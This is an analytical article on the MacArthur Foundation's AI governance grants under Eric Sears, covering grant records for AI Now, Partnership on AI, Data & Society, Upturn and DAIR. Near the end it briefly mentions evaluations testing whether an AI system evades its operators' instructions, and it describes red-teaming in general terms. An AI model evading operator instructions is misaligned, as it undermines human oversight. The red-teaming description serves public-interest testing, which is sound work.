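# Eric Sears and the MacArthur Foundation's grants for AI governance and accountability

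## MacArthur's technology program and Eric Sears's case for it

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation is a large private foundation in Chicago that funds its grants from an endowment. Its programs range from criminal justice and climate to journalism and the MacArthur Fellows awards, for which it is best known. Its Technology in the Public Interest program funds work on the social effects and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The grants go to research institutes, advocacy groups and professional networks that study how AI systems affect people, for instance in hospitals, schools and banks, and that press for rules. Eric Sears directs the program and has explained the reasons for it in a series of essays on the foundation's website.

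MacArthur now funds AI work in other ways too, so a MacArthur grant with "AI" in its description does not necessarily come from Sears's program. Mack and Sears mention two examples in an essay mostly about the foundation's own use of AI tools. AI Opportunity, a newer program, is meant to broaden the range of people who create, use and benefit from AI. Humanity AI is a joint initiative of ten foundations.

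### Who gets a grant

The MacArthur Foundation says on its *Technology in the Public Interest* strategy page that it does not currently accept unsolicited proposals, though it welcomes ideas. The previous version of the page, last updated in June 2022, included the same rule and stated that grants "were made by invitation only". In practice, program staff look for organizations, invite them, and choose which to fund. Mack and Sears write that MacArthur will never use AI to make a grant.

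The MacArthur Foundation classifies its *Technology in the Public Interest* program as "field support". According to the program's overview page, the foundation awards such grants to "a limited number of anchor organizations and special projects". The page does not define "anchor organization", but the term presumably means a group stable enough that others in the field depend on it.

Because the program has no open call, there is no pool of rejected applicants to compare with the grantees. Outsiders can see which groups the program funded and read the general reasons for funding such groups, but not which other groups the staff considered or why those groups were not chosen.

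### Reading the grant records

MacArthur's website has a page for each grantee that lists the year, length and amount of every grant, with a sentence or two on its purpose. The amount covers the whole length of the grant, so an award of $900,000 over three years comes to $300,000 a year. The year is when MacArthur made the award, and the group may still be spending the money long afterward. Adding up awards by calendar year can therefore make steady support look like a sharp rise followed by a fall. The pages also leave out the grantee's total budget, so the figures alone do not show whether a group could have managed without MacArthur.

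A grant's purpose line usually shows whether it is general operating support or a project grant. Recipients may spend general operating support on any part of their work, including rent, salaries and an unexpected lawsuit. (MacArthur's records also use "general support" or "flexible support".) A project grant pays for one stated activity, such as a workshop or a report. The MacArthur Foundation says the program gives general operating support "whenever possible" to organizations that contribute to more than one of its approaches. The foundation's president, John Palfrey, expressed the same preference for MacArthur as a whole in *Returning to Fundamental Truths, Building an Inclusive Future* (2025), where he wrote of making grants flexible where possible.

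A project grant for a report can be traced to that report, but general operating support helps keep a whole organization running, and MacArthur's money mixes with that of other funders. Nobody can say which of the group's findings or court filings MacArthur paid for. Groups like this support because it isn't tied to specific work, which lets them set their own agenda.

Grants can also be harder to find when they go through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages money for a group without its own legal status. The sponsor signs the grant agreement, keeps the accounts and usually takes a fee, while the group does the work. For example, at the NetGain Partnership, a collaboration of foundations that fund technology work, the New Venture Fund served as fiscal sponsor for a fellowship program for university students interested in technology and public policy. A search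 for the fellowship by name in a funder's database might find nothing, because the grant is listed under the sponsor's name.

The MacArthur Foundation's grantee page for one sponsor lists news items from its Technology in the Public Interest program alongside items from its nuclear weapons program and the MacArthur Fellows. The sponsor's grant total would therefore be a poor guide to AI spending, and the purpose line of each grant has to be read to identify which ones concern AI.

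### Sears's route to the program

Sears worked in human rights before moving to AI. At Amnesty International USA in Washington, Sears launched and managed a campaign to reform US counterterrorism policy and helped create the organization's crisis response program, according to the MacArthur Foundation's staff profile, *Eric Sears*. Sears then worked in the Crimes Against Humanity Program at Human Rights First in New York. By 2014 Sears was a program officer in MacArthur's human rights program, where the job included grants for "an open and secure internet", according to a biography for the Cyber Dialogue conference.

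The technology program grew out of that period. An older World Economic Forum biography, *Eric Sears*, describes Sears as a senior program officer who "established and manages" MacArthur's work on civil liberties in the digital age and on the social implications of machine intelligence. The later staff profile gives the title of associate director, which is also out of date. Sears signs as Director in the MacArthur Foundation's *What Our Directors Learned from the Field in 2025* and in the essays published since.

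### The argument for foundation money

Sears made an early version of the case in January 2017, in *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the public interest problems AI raises were unlikely to get proper attention "without philanthropy's help" (Sears, 2017). Sears listed biased systems, systems that nobody can understand or hold to account, and threats to civil rights and security. Sears did not yet claim that companies were untrustworthy, and announced in the same essay that he was joining the board of the Partnership on AI, which AI companies and nonprofits were then setting up together.

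That claim is central to the two essays that make the full argument, both of which MacArthur published without a date. In the first, on advanced AI and its governance, Sears mentions the European Union's December 2023 agreement on its AI Act and refers to Google's chatbot Bard as "now Gemini", a name Google adopted in February 2024. The essay therefore probably dates from early 2024. The second, by Sears and Leah Castleberry, presents a new five-year strategy and mentions Humanity AI, which the foundations launched in October 2025, so it dates from late 2025 or the first half of 2026. Castleberry is a program officer who earlier worked on Meta's Civil Rights Team, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Leah Y. Castleberry*.

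The argument starts from the premise that technology companies "primarily answer to their investors and shareholders", as Sears writes in another undated essay, *Advancing Affirmative Visions of Technology Rooted in the Public Interest*. The early 2024 essay makes the same point in terms of incentives, arguing that companies move fast and break things because they have no reason yet to behave differently.

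Sears treats this as obvious and does not discuss firms that have tried to write other goals into their charters. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. But the form permits restraint without requiring much of it, and a company that needs billions of dollars for computing has to keep investors willing to fund it. The premise is right about commercial pressure but too simple as a description of directors' duties at every AI company.

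From there Sears concludes that companies cannot be left to govern themselves. In early 2024 he said they "have a role to play" in informing regulation and in their own responsible practices, but "cannot be relied upon to act alone". In the later essay, Sears and Castleberry say companies "must play a role" in testing AI systems, but would not rely on them to set up and maintain the methods, "given their incentives and behaviors to date". The appeal to past behavior is new, and it would be stronger if the essay gave examples.

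Both essays also stress how much power the companies hold, and the later one describes a "handful" of firms whose vision drives the future of AI. In a Newsweek opinion piece, *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. This figure shows how little of the frontier belongs to universities and governments, but it doesn't show how few companies there are.

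In an essay from early 2024, Sears argued against leaving AI governance to governments because they had barely begun work on it. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, the European Union had just agreed on its law, and companies were spending heavily on lobbying over what came next. "The next three to five years will be defining," Sears wrote. Sears was fairly hopeful about the executive order, writing that it went a long way toward addressing civil and human rights concerns that outside researchers and advocates had raised.

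President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Ten days later, in *Prioritizing Safety and Rights in AI Technology*, an essay mainly about talk of an "AI arms race", Sears warned of "a real risk" that such rules would "be swept aside". Foundations could step back if government is only starting and will presumably catch up, but they have no obvious point at which to stop if it may undo its own rules every few years.

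Sears therefore concludes that private foundations must pay for civil society groups that can shape the rules, and must do so "for the foreseeable future". The affirmative visions essay adds that the money should go to work that philanthropy must lead because others cannot do it, or will not because it is against their interest. In *10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*, the MacArthur Foundation's announcement of a set of AI grants, Palfrey likewise calls it "essential" that philanthropy fund organizations to help shape AI governance. In a published conversation, Palfrey and J. Nathan Matias, who runs a Cornell University laboratory that studies technology's effects on society, make a related case for technology research that does not depend on industry.

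This last step is the weakest. If companies can't check themselves and regulators are slow, somebody else should do the checking, but foundations are only one candidate. A legislature could set up a public testing body, or require companies to pay for auditors they don't choose. Sears doesn't weigh these options. The best defense of foundation funding is that somebody has to draft and argue for such laws before they exist, and companies have little reason to fund that work. This supports using foundation money until the laws are in place. The case for a permanent arrangement is weaker, because the program's stated aim is democratic oversight and a foundation's trustees don't answer to voters either.

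### From equity and justice to evaluation and audit

The program has had two strategies that can be compared in MacArthur's own words. Sears and Castleberry date its first field support strategy to 2020. The earlier text, still online, is marked "Updated June 2022" and may not match what the program adopted in 2020. In the affirmative visions essay, Sears mentions a "new strategy" launched "last year" and names the Distributed AI Research Institute, which opened in December 2021, as a grantee. That suggests a launch in 2021 or 2022, so it is safest to read the wording below as the 2022 strategy.

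| | Text of June 2022 | Current five-year strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Advance equity and justice" by strengthening an "ecosystem" of people, organizations and networks | "Strengthen democratic oversight and innovation" in AI governance, through evaluation, auditing and accountability |
| Approaches | A diverse ecosystem; networks and connections; knowledge of technology's social impacts; movement building; norms and laws that protect rights | Research; policy; practitioner networks |
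| Technologies | The internet, social media platforms, AI | AI |
| People it names first | "Historically marginalized" people and the organizations they lead | "People, communities, and society" |
| Side explorations | Early-stage technologies that raise civil and human rights questions | AI with national security and geopolitics; linguistic diversity in AI |

The largest loss is movement building, an approach that in 2022 covered grassroots organizing and helping advocacy groups for marginalized communities build capacity. Nothing in the three current approaches explicitly replaces it. Social media is also no longer a separate subject. In its old rationale, the MacArthur Foundation wrote that AI can amplify biases that uphold "racism, sexism, White supremacy, and other forms of oppression". It now writes only that AI systems can "exacerbate inequities".

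Much of the earlier version remains. Both versions include research, law and networks, but the networks' membership has changed. In 2022 they linked researchers with advocates, organizers and policymakers, and now they consist of practitioners who deploy AI in fields such as health care and education. The preference for general operating support is the same. The line about technology being "an old story about power" also reappears, now in the plural.

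The new strategy adds two methods, AI evaluations and AI audits. Sears and Castleberry use "evaluation" to mean a broad assessment of a system's performance for safety and risk, and "audit" to mean a rigorous review, usually against a defined standard or regulation, to verify compliance. An evaluation of software that ranks job applicants might run thousands of applications through it and measure how often it makes mistakes and which applicants they affect. An audit would compare the results with an existing rule, such as New York City's, which bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent independent bias audit. Without a rule, an auditor has little to check the system against. The program's research and policy approaches therefore depend on each other, since better measurements aren't binding until a regulator adopts them and a law requiring audits achieves little if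 nobody knows how to do them well.

MacArthur has kept revising the text since the new strategy came out. Longterm Wiki's *MacArthur Foundation*, a third-party reference page, preserves a copy from March 20, 2026 in which the foundation wrote that accountability mechanisms should be based on the experiences of "communities most vulnerable to AI harms". MacArthur has since removed that sentence. In the current version, it asks for oversight that looks at how AI affects people, communities and society, but doesn't mention who is most exposed.

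Sears and Castleberry say they added evaluation and audit because nobody can govern AI well without shared ways of testing it. Neither they nor the strategy page explains why equity, justice and movement building were dropped from the goal and the list of approaches. The closest thing to an explanation is Sears's contribution to the directors' reflections on 2025, which the MacArthur Foundation headed "A Shared Language on AI Governance". After talks with religious leaders, scholars, and experts in national security, finance, health care and other fields, Sears concluded that vocabulary can get in the way of cooperation and that people should adapt the language they use, "without compromising our core values". The new strategy may reflect that advice, but Sears does not mention the strategy in the passage.

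The change in wording does not prove that the program changed its grantees. Sears and Castleberry still want methods that "center communities" and benefits that are "more equitably shared", and an organization that the program chose for its work on racial bias may also be very good at auditing hiring software.

### Claims that AI threatens humanity

Both main essays present the idea that AI could end or permanently cripple human civilization as something people in the industry say. In early 2024 Sears listed it among the "ideological positions" around AI and noted that some leaders who warn of existential risk are "eagerly creating" the technology and "seek to profit from" it. In the later essay, Sears and Castleberry write that company leaders swing between two extremes, AI as a cure for the world's problems and AI "threatening the future of humanity", and advise readers to understand the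 companies' motives "through the lens of power".

Sears never says that the danger is unreal, and the essays don't explain how a company gains by telling customers that its product might kill them. Critics of the industry usually argue that the warning makes the product sound immensely powerful, draws regulators' attention away from existing harms, and invites rules that only the richest firms can afford to follow. This explanation is partly plausible, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

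Many people warn that AI could cause human extinction without standing to gain from saying so. The researcher Jacob Coxon gave this warning when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as the Center for AI Safety reported that month in its newsletter *AISN #81*. A departing employee may still own shares, but Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, which is an unlikely way to promote a company. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, is endorsed by the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, among others. None of these three sells AI models. Losing control of AI is a large part of what people who fear extinction have in mind, though the two are not the same.

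Philanthropy is also divided. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the page of a Coefficient Giving fund that has made more than 570 grants, lists "loss of control" among the serious risks of AI, along with misuse and accidents. A funder's donors can hold shares in AI companies, so it may not be entirely disinterested, but it is hard to class a grantmaker with company leaders promoting their products. If having an interest is a reason for suspicion, it applies a little to Sears too, since he runs a foundation program and argues that such programs are necessary.

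The suggestion that existential risk is mainly a story told by AI companies is wrong, but the main argument doesn't depend on it. If the companies' warnings are exaggerated, outsiders should test their systems and say so, and there is even more reason not to leave testing to firms with investors to satisfy if the warnings are accurate. Coxon's complaint also supports Sears's second premise, because Coxon is a former insider who says that two leading companies cannot be trusted to restrain themselves.

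The disagreement could affect what the program pays for. Neither strategy lists loss of human control among the harms it is meant to address, and the current one mentions security, inequity, accuracy and human rights. But Sears and Castleberry define evaluation as covering "safety and risk", which would already include a test of whether an AI system evades its operators' instructions.

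## Grants to AI Now Institute and Partnership on AI

MacArthur was funding the AI Now Institute and Partnership on AI several years before its technology program had a written strategy. AI Now is a policy research institute that refuses money from companies and wants governments to rein in the technology industry. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit forum in which AI companies, campaigners and academics meet and draw up voluntary guidance. MacArthur has therefore funded both outside pressure on companies and efforts to change them from within, which are two responses to the view that companies can't govern themselves.

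MacArthur records the grants on three pages. MacArthur Foundation's *New York University* lists AI Now's awards up to 2019, when the institute was part of the university. MacArthur Foundation's *Aspiration* lists a 2025 award under the charity that was AI Now's fiscal sponsor. MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists the Partnership's grants under its full legal name.

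| Grantee | Year | Amount | Length | Purpose | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | 2016 | $25,000 | 4 months | 2016 symposium | |
| AI Now | 2017 | $10,000 | 4 months | 2017 symposium | |
| AI Now | 2017 | $1,500,000 | 4 years 3 months | General operating support | $353,000 |
| AI Now | 2018 | $15,000 | 1 month | Workshop on challenging algorithms in court | |
| AI Now | 2019 | $40,000 | 5 months | Two more such workshops | |
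| AI Now | 2025 | $300,000 | 1 year | General operating support | $300,000 |
| Partnership on AI | 2017 | $1,000,000 | 2 years | General operating support | $500,000 |
| Partnership on AI | 2019 | $5,000 | 1 month | Event on ethics at an AI research conference | |
| Partnership on AI | 2020 | $800,000 | 2 years 6 months | General operating support | $320,000 |
| Partnership on AI | 2022 | $750,000 | 3 years | General operating support | $250,000 |
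| Partnership on AI | 2025 | $750,000 | 3 years 2 months | General operating support | $237,000 |

By the end of 2025, AI Now had received $1.89 million and the Partnership $3.305 million. Each has since received $500,000 from Humanity AI, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* and Partnership on AI (2026).

### AI Now's grants and a gap of several years

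AI Now's five grants through New York University total $1.59 million, nearly all of it from the large 2017 award. That award funded research and policy work on bias, labor, basic rights, and the safety of critical infrastructure. MacArthur wrote in the grant description that much of AI Now's work took place through partnerships, including with industry, which would be an unusual description of the institute today.

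The 2017 grant ended between spring 2021 and spring 2022, depending on the month it started. Neither the university's page nor Aspiration's lists an award to AI Now from 2020 through 2024, so the institute seems to have gone at least two and a half years without MacArthur money, though a grant through another sponsor wouldn't appear on either page. This is consistent with *AI Now Institute*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups, which lists MacArthur as a past supporter based on AI Now's own funding page as of June 2024. MacArthur has not explained the gap.

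Other foundations supported AI Now before MacArthur resumed its funding in 2025. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research* records a grant of $170,000 from March 2022, and Ford then gave $575,000 for the two years to March 2025. MacArthur's 2025 funding provided flexible support while AI Now built up its work on AI and national security.

### What the court workshops produced

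The 2018 and 2019 project grants, $55,000 in all, paid for meetings of lawyers who challenge governments' use of decision-making software in court. Such software might decide how many hours of home care a disabled person gets, or which teachers a school district should sanction. AI Now held the first workshop on June 22, 2018, with a racial justice center at NYU's law school and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, according to AI Now's *Current Strategies for Litigating Government Use of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Lawyers who had brought cases explained how they found their evidence, whom they chose to sue, and what they would do differently.

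The report that came out of it, AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), describes legal strategies for challenging the software government agencies use to make decisions. Agencies often buy this software from vendors who treat its workings as a trade secret. Lawyers had some success against the secrecy with procedural due process, the constitutional rule that government must give people notice and a fair chance to contest a decision that harms them. In Houston, a teachers' union won the right to go to trial because the school district had not given teachers meaningful access to the system that scored them. Lawyers in Arkansas discovered that the state's home care software misjudged the needs of people with cerebral palsy or diabetes only after they examined its code. Some of the faults were in the system's assumptions and others were in the programming.

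A second workshop in June 2019 returned to the same cases, and the news was mixed. Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019), in *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*, describe what had happened since the victories:

- In Arkansas, nurses had been able to recommend up to eight hours of care a day, and the algorithm cut the best case for most people to five. Legal Aid got it struck down after nearly three years. The state's replacement then found about 30 percent of the people on the program ineligible, though neither the eligibility rules nor their conditions had changed.
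- In Washington, DC, a judge refused to admit a violence risk score in one child's sentencing. Other judges went on ordering the same assessment.
- Idaho agreed to fix its formula for disability services and to consult the people who depended on them. It later asked for five more years, and the two sides were still in court over the terms.
- Oregon had written a 30 percent cut straight into its assessment tool. Faced with the Idaho ruling, it quickly agreed to restore people's hours while it developed a new one.

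The first of the report's ten recommendations, which follows from this record, is that advocates should judge a lawsuit by whether the agency changes, rather than by whether it stops using one piece of software. The report also recommends rules that let criminal defense lawyers inspect police software, and state laws like the one in Illinois that lets people sue over misuse of their biometric data.

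MacArthur can't take credit for the court victories, which came before the workshops. It funded a way for lawyers in one state to learn from lawyers in another, and Oregon's quick retreat suggests how useful that can be. In MuckRock's *In case after case, courts reshape the rules around AI*, AI Now's policy director, Rashida Richardson, similarly described the aim as helping advocates already working on these cases. Washington State's courts host a copy of the first report on their website, so it reached at least a little beyond the workshop participants.

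The 2019 grant also covered a European workshop. *Litigating algorithms* (Jansen Reventlow, 2019) describes a two-day meeting in Berlin that was probably this workshop. AI Now ran the meeting with the Digital Freedom Fund, a group that supports digital rights lawsuits in Europe. Litigators came from the US, Europe and Latin America, and the organizers promised a joint publication on the cases for the following spring.

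### AI Now's refusal of corporate money

Since mid-2022 the AI Now Institute has operated independently of the university and has taken no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it studies. Its earlier funders included Microsoft Research and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as well as MacArthur, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several others, according to InfluenceWatch. Its founders were Kate Crawford, a scholar at Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google for more than a decade.

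AI Now did not become a separate legal entity as soon as it left the university, and Aspiration was still its fiscal sponsor in 2025. Its own corporation first appears in a funder's records in November 2025, when the Ford Foundation granted "AI Now Institute Inc" $367,500 in general support for research on diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power in the industry. AI Now describes itself today as a charity in its own right, so anyone tracing its funding has to search under three names.

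AI Now's refusal of corporate money doesn't rule out money made in technology. In June 2024 its supporters included the Omidyar Network and Luminate, both founded by Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Accepting their support is consistent with that refusal because a foundation doesn't have a product to protect in the way that Microsoft does, but wealthy donors also have views about the industry.

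AI Now says that its funding is generally not tied to specific projects and that it doesn't let funders dictate its research areas or influence its findings. General operating support makes this promise easier to keep, but outsiders can't check it directly. A funder can also have influence without asking for changes to the research, by picking groups whose views it already likes or declining to renew a grant. A small institute will know this when it plans its work. The distinction between unrestricted and directed funding isn't always clear either. AI Now could spend MacArthur's 2025 grant freely, but the grant description names the subject that MacArthur had in mind.

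There is some evidence that AI Now doesn't simply write what its funders want. According to InfluenceWatch's summary, AI Now's 2023 report on the industry called for regulators to go beyond audits, which are one of the main tools in MacArthur's current strategy. MacArthur funded the institute again anyway. One policy disagreement doesn't prove that AI Now is independent.

### Why Sears helped to set up the Partnership

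Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft originally funded Partnership on AI. In the January 2017 essay announcing MacArthur's involvement, Sears hoped for an open platform where companies, civil society and academics could "rigorously discuss" AI's effects on society. He expected it to support best practices, address ethics and privacy, and help the public understand the technology. He presented it as one of several new groups that would work alongside each other. He didn't discuss how the forum should handle disagreements between the companies and the other participants, which turned out to be its main difficulty.

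The Partnership's rules are meant to keep the companies from controlling it. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and nonprofit organizations. The main corporate gifts come without conditions on their use. Directors approve the overall strategy and admit new partners, but they don't decide the conclusions of particular projects.

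Equal seats don't give the two sides equal power, though. A company can withhold its cooperation or its yearly contribution, and the forum can't make it adopt anything. Corporations supplied 53 percent of revenue and philanthropy the other 47 percent, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The best argument for MacArthur's operating grants is that without foundations, the companies would be paying for almost all of a body that is supposed to question them.

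MacArthur's 2022 grant averages $250,000 a year, about 3 percent of the $9.02 million in 2024 revenue reported in Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). The Partnership ran a deficit of about $1.5 million in 2023, so it could probably survive losing MacArthur's support, but probably not the loss of foundation funding generally. MacArthur's support has fallen from $500,000 a year under the first grant to about $237,000 under the latest.

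### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership in about 2019. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", and warned that ethical principles were only a first step toward binding safeguards. It resigned in October 2020.

Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society systematically, and it saw a shrinking role for groups like itself. Its second complaint would apply even to a forum that worked well, because Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and members with such different views were never going to agree on one.

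In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, answered the complaint about results by saying that changing industry practice takes time and that the organization had only had programs for two years. As examples of progress, she said that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes and that the Partnership had influenced how some companies handled fairness problems. She wouldn't name the companies or organizations involved in the fairness work. Asking for patience was reasonable for such a young organization, but outsiders couldn't verify most of the progress she described, and joining a contest takes little effort from a company.

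Lyons said of facial recognition that the Partnership decides case by case where it can be most useful, and that it wasn't always best placed to take a stance. It had instead published an educational guide to the technology. But it had taken a firm position against using algorithms to decide who stays in jail before trial. The likely difference is that Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition, while pretrial risk scores weren't an important business for the founding companies. Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition to US police that June, during mass protests against racism in policing. Public pressure is a more plausible cause than discussions within the Partnership.

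Access Now was therefore right that the forum was a poor place to seek a ban, but the forum can still be useful. The Partnership on AI has since published case studies from 18 organizations, including Google, that support its guidelines on AI-generated media. The organizations wrote the case studies themselves and follow the guidelines voluntarily, but they are named, so a reader can compare what they say with what they do. The US government's standards agency, NIST, cited another Partnership report, which examined how AI developers document the effects of their models. Such work can help a regulator who already intends to act, and it needs the cooperation of people inside the companies.

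Membership gives a rough idea of who still finds the forum worthwhile. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not on the list of partners in the 2025 annual report. Their reasons for leaving may be unrelated to Access Now's. The American Civil Liberties Union has stayed. The list also includes AI Now, which refuses the industry's money but still shares a forum with it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are partners but Anthropic is not, so a major AI developer is not part of any agreement the members reach.

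### Sears's seat on the board

Sears joined the Partnership's first full board at the Partnership's invitation and MacArthur's request. The board first met on February 3, 2017, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). Sears served as founding vice chair, alongside a chair from Microsoft, until October 2023 and then remained as an ordinary director, as Partnership on AI (2023) announced. He left the board in 2024. The Partnership appointed six directors that year, including Lori McGlinchey, who runs the Ford Foundation's technology program, so a foundation official still had a seat.

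MacArthur made four of its five grants to the Partnership, worth $2.555 million, while Sears was on the board. His roles conflicted, because he was helping to oversee an organization that his employer funded, in the field where he led MacArthur's grantmaking. His board seat gave MacArthur a say in the Partnership's strategy and a much closer view of its work than a grant report provides, but it also made MacArthur a less detached judge of whether the Partnership deserved more money. MacArthur's renewals are therefore weaker evidence of the Partnership's quality than renewals from a funder without a board seat would be.

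Sears's board seat doesn't show that he shaped the Partnership's findings, which its rules bar directors from controlling. There is also no sign that he profited, since the Partnership describes its directors as volunteers. Foundations often handle such conflicts by having the staff member step aside from the grant decision. MacArthur doesn't say on its grantee page whether Sears did.

MacArthur made the 2025 grant after Sears had left, at almost the same yearly rate as the previous grant. The foundation's support evidently didn't depend on having a seat, although Sears still directed the program.

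## Operating grants to Data &amp; Society, Upturn and the Distributed AI Research Institute

MacArthur has supported Data & Society, Upturn and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) more steadily than it supported AI Now. It gives each group general operating support for two or three years at a time, renews that support, and gives two of the three groups additional small grants for meetings and research. The program uses these grants for field-building, which means funding organizations, networks and meetings so that people working separately come to form a recognized field.

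Data & Society is a research institute in New York that studies how AI and other data-driven technologies affect people, especially at work. Upturn, in Washington, DC, combines computer science with law and works with civil rights groups on the technology used in courts, policing, housing, hiring and public benefits. The Distributed AI Research Institute does AI research with and for marginalized communities around the world. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded it a year after leaving Google in a dispute over a research paper.

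| Grantee | Year | Operating grant | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | 2016 | $400,000 | 2 years | $200,000 |
| Data & Society | 2018 | $600,000 | 2 years | $300,000 |
| Data & Society | 2020 | $900,000 | 3 years | $300,000 |
| Data & Society | 2024 | $1,400,000 | 3 years | $467,000 |
| Upturn | 2017 | $750,000 | 3 years | $250,000 |
| Upturn | 2020 | $750,000 | 3 years | $250,000 |
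| Upturn | 2024 | $900,000 | 3 years | $300,000 |
| DAIR | 2025 | $800,000 | 1 year 10 months | $436,000 |

### Data & Society

The MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* page lists 14 grants from 2014 to 2024, worth $4.76 million. That total overstates the spending on AI because it includes $875,000 from 2014 for work on privacy and trust in Connected Learning, MacArthur's separate effort to prepare young people for the digital age. The four operating grants make up 85 percent of the remaining $3.885 million. Even this amount covers more than AI, because in 2020 the institute was also studying media manipulation and health data.

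MacArthur funded AI research here before Sears wrote about the subject. Another 2014 grant, of $400,000, paid for a study of "intelligent systems", software that takes over judgments from human managers in fields such as medicine and finance. The researchers were to look for legal principles that held across those fields and draft recommendations.

The operating grants seem to have run back to back. Data & Society's list of funders by year dates MacArthur's last two large grants to 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. Between 2020 and 2024, the institute dropped two of its four research tracks and added one on how marginalized groups build trust online, without having to renegotiate its support.

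MacArthur's description of Data & Society also changed. In 2016 it wrote that the institute worked to inform debates "instead of taking a particular position" on the issues. In 2024 it attributed a broad position to the institute, writing that its research shows why these systems "must be grounded in equity and human dignity".

### Upturn

The MacArthur Foundation has given Upturn five grants totaling $2.455 million, according to the foundation's *Upturn* page. Upturn's operating support stayed at $250,000 a year for two grants, then rose to $300,000. US consumer prices rose by more than a quarter between 2017 and 2024, so the latest grant is worth slightly less per year than the first after inflation. Data & Society's support grew much faster than inflation.

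The 2017 grant was unrestricted, but MacArthur expected Upturn to expand its work on AI through research reports, joint statements of principles with other groups, scholarly articles, and engagement with the major companies developing AI. The 2024 description doesn't mention engaging companies. It describes a group that investigates how automation shapes people's opportunities and then presses for policy changes, alongside defense lawyers, litigators and community advocates. MacArthur had also expected AI Now to work with industry in 2017, so the change isn't unique to Upturn.

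### DAIR and its fiscal sponsor

The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* page lists a single grant, of $800,000 in 2025. MacArthur had already made two flexible grants to DAIR between 2021 and 2023 through Code for Science and Society, the institute's fiscal sponsor at the time. The foundation's descriptions of those grants don't give amounts, so its total support for DAIR is at least $800,000.

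In the earlier description, DAIR is a new organization that focuses on the needs of Black people and both builds AI and examines it for harms. The later one lists three areas of work, which MacArthur repeated in 2025. They are gathering data that marginalized groups can use to argue for change, developing research methods that don't exploit the people being studied, and imagining different kinds of technology.

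Ford has given DAIR far more than the known MacArthur figure. It committed $1 million in October 2021 (Ford Foundation, *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, 2021) and $1.1 million in 2023, both through the same sponsor. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* (2025) records another $1.25 million, paid to DAIR directly, for a period ending in September 2026. The Rockefeller Foundation (2021) also helped pay to start the institute. MacArthur was thus one of several early funders of DAIR, and probably not the largest.

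### Small grants for meetings

Besides the operating grants that keep a group's staff employed, MacArthur makes much smaller grants to bring them together with people from other groups. Upturn received $25,000 in 2023 for a strategy meeting on federal AI policy and $30,000 in 2024 for another meeting on US AI policy that December. The second meeting fell between Donald Trump's election and his return to office, when advocates had good reason to compare plans.

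Data & Society's small grants are more varied:

- $12,000 in 2019 for a workshop that brought together artists, academics and technologists of color to discuss how people create AI systems
- $41,000 in 2019 for research on whether ridehail companies in New York discriminated in wages and prices
- $20,000 in 2021 and $35,000 in 2023 for conferences of a network of scholars who study how online platforms make and enforce their rules
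- $40,000 in 2023 for research and policy work on putting the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into practice

The last of these is now outdated. The Blueprint was a nonbinding set of principles from the Biden administration. A group funded only to carry it out would have been in trouble by January 2025, but Data & Society had a $1.4 million operating grant to fall back on.

The sponsor that handled DAIR's money also received MacArthur grants for REAL ML, a network that helps researchers turn studies of algorithms into practical action. One grant paid for an online workshop in December 2022 where data scientists, journalists and advocates worked together on ongoing projects. Another paid for an event on generative AI. These grants are closer to field-building in the strict sense than the large operating grants, because their main purpose was to connect people from different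 groups.

### Red-teaming and the later turn to evaluation

On March 20, 2025, the MacArthur Foundation announced "Red-Teaming in the Public Interest", a study by Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Red-teamers search for the worst case, while ordinary tests measure how often a model answers a fixed set of questions correctly. They try a request, change the wording or the imagined scenario if the model behaves well, and record whatever breaks it so that the developer can reproduce the failure.

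A company's own red team will probably try to extract dangerous instructions or embarrassing remarks. A tenants' group might check whether a chatbot gives wrong advice about evictions, which could do more damage to the tenants it serves. Bringing in outsiders widens the search, but even then, red-teaming can show that a failure is possible without showing how common it is, and the company doesn't have to fix anything.

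The study dates from before the program presented its strategy for AI evaluation and auditing. One of the program's oldest grantees was already working on the subject, and MacArthur had funded AI on the Ground, the institute's program on assessing AI systems, since at least 2020. The new strategy may draw partly on work that grantees had chosen to do with flexible money. If so, that supports the case for operating grants, because a funder that specified every project would have had less to learn from.

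### Affirmative visions

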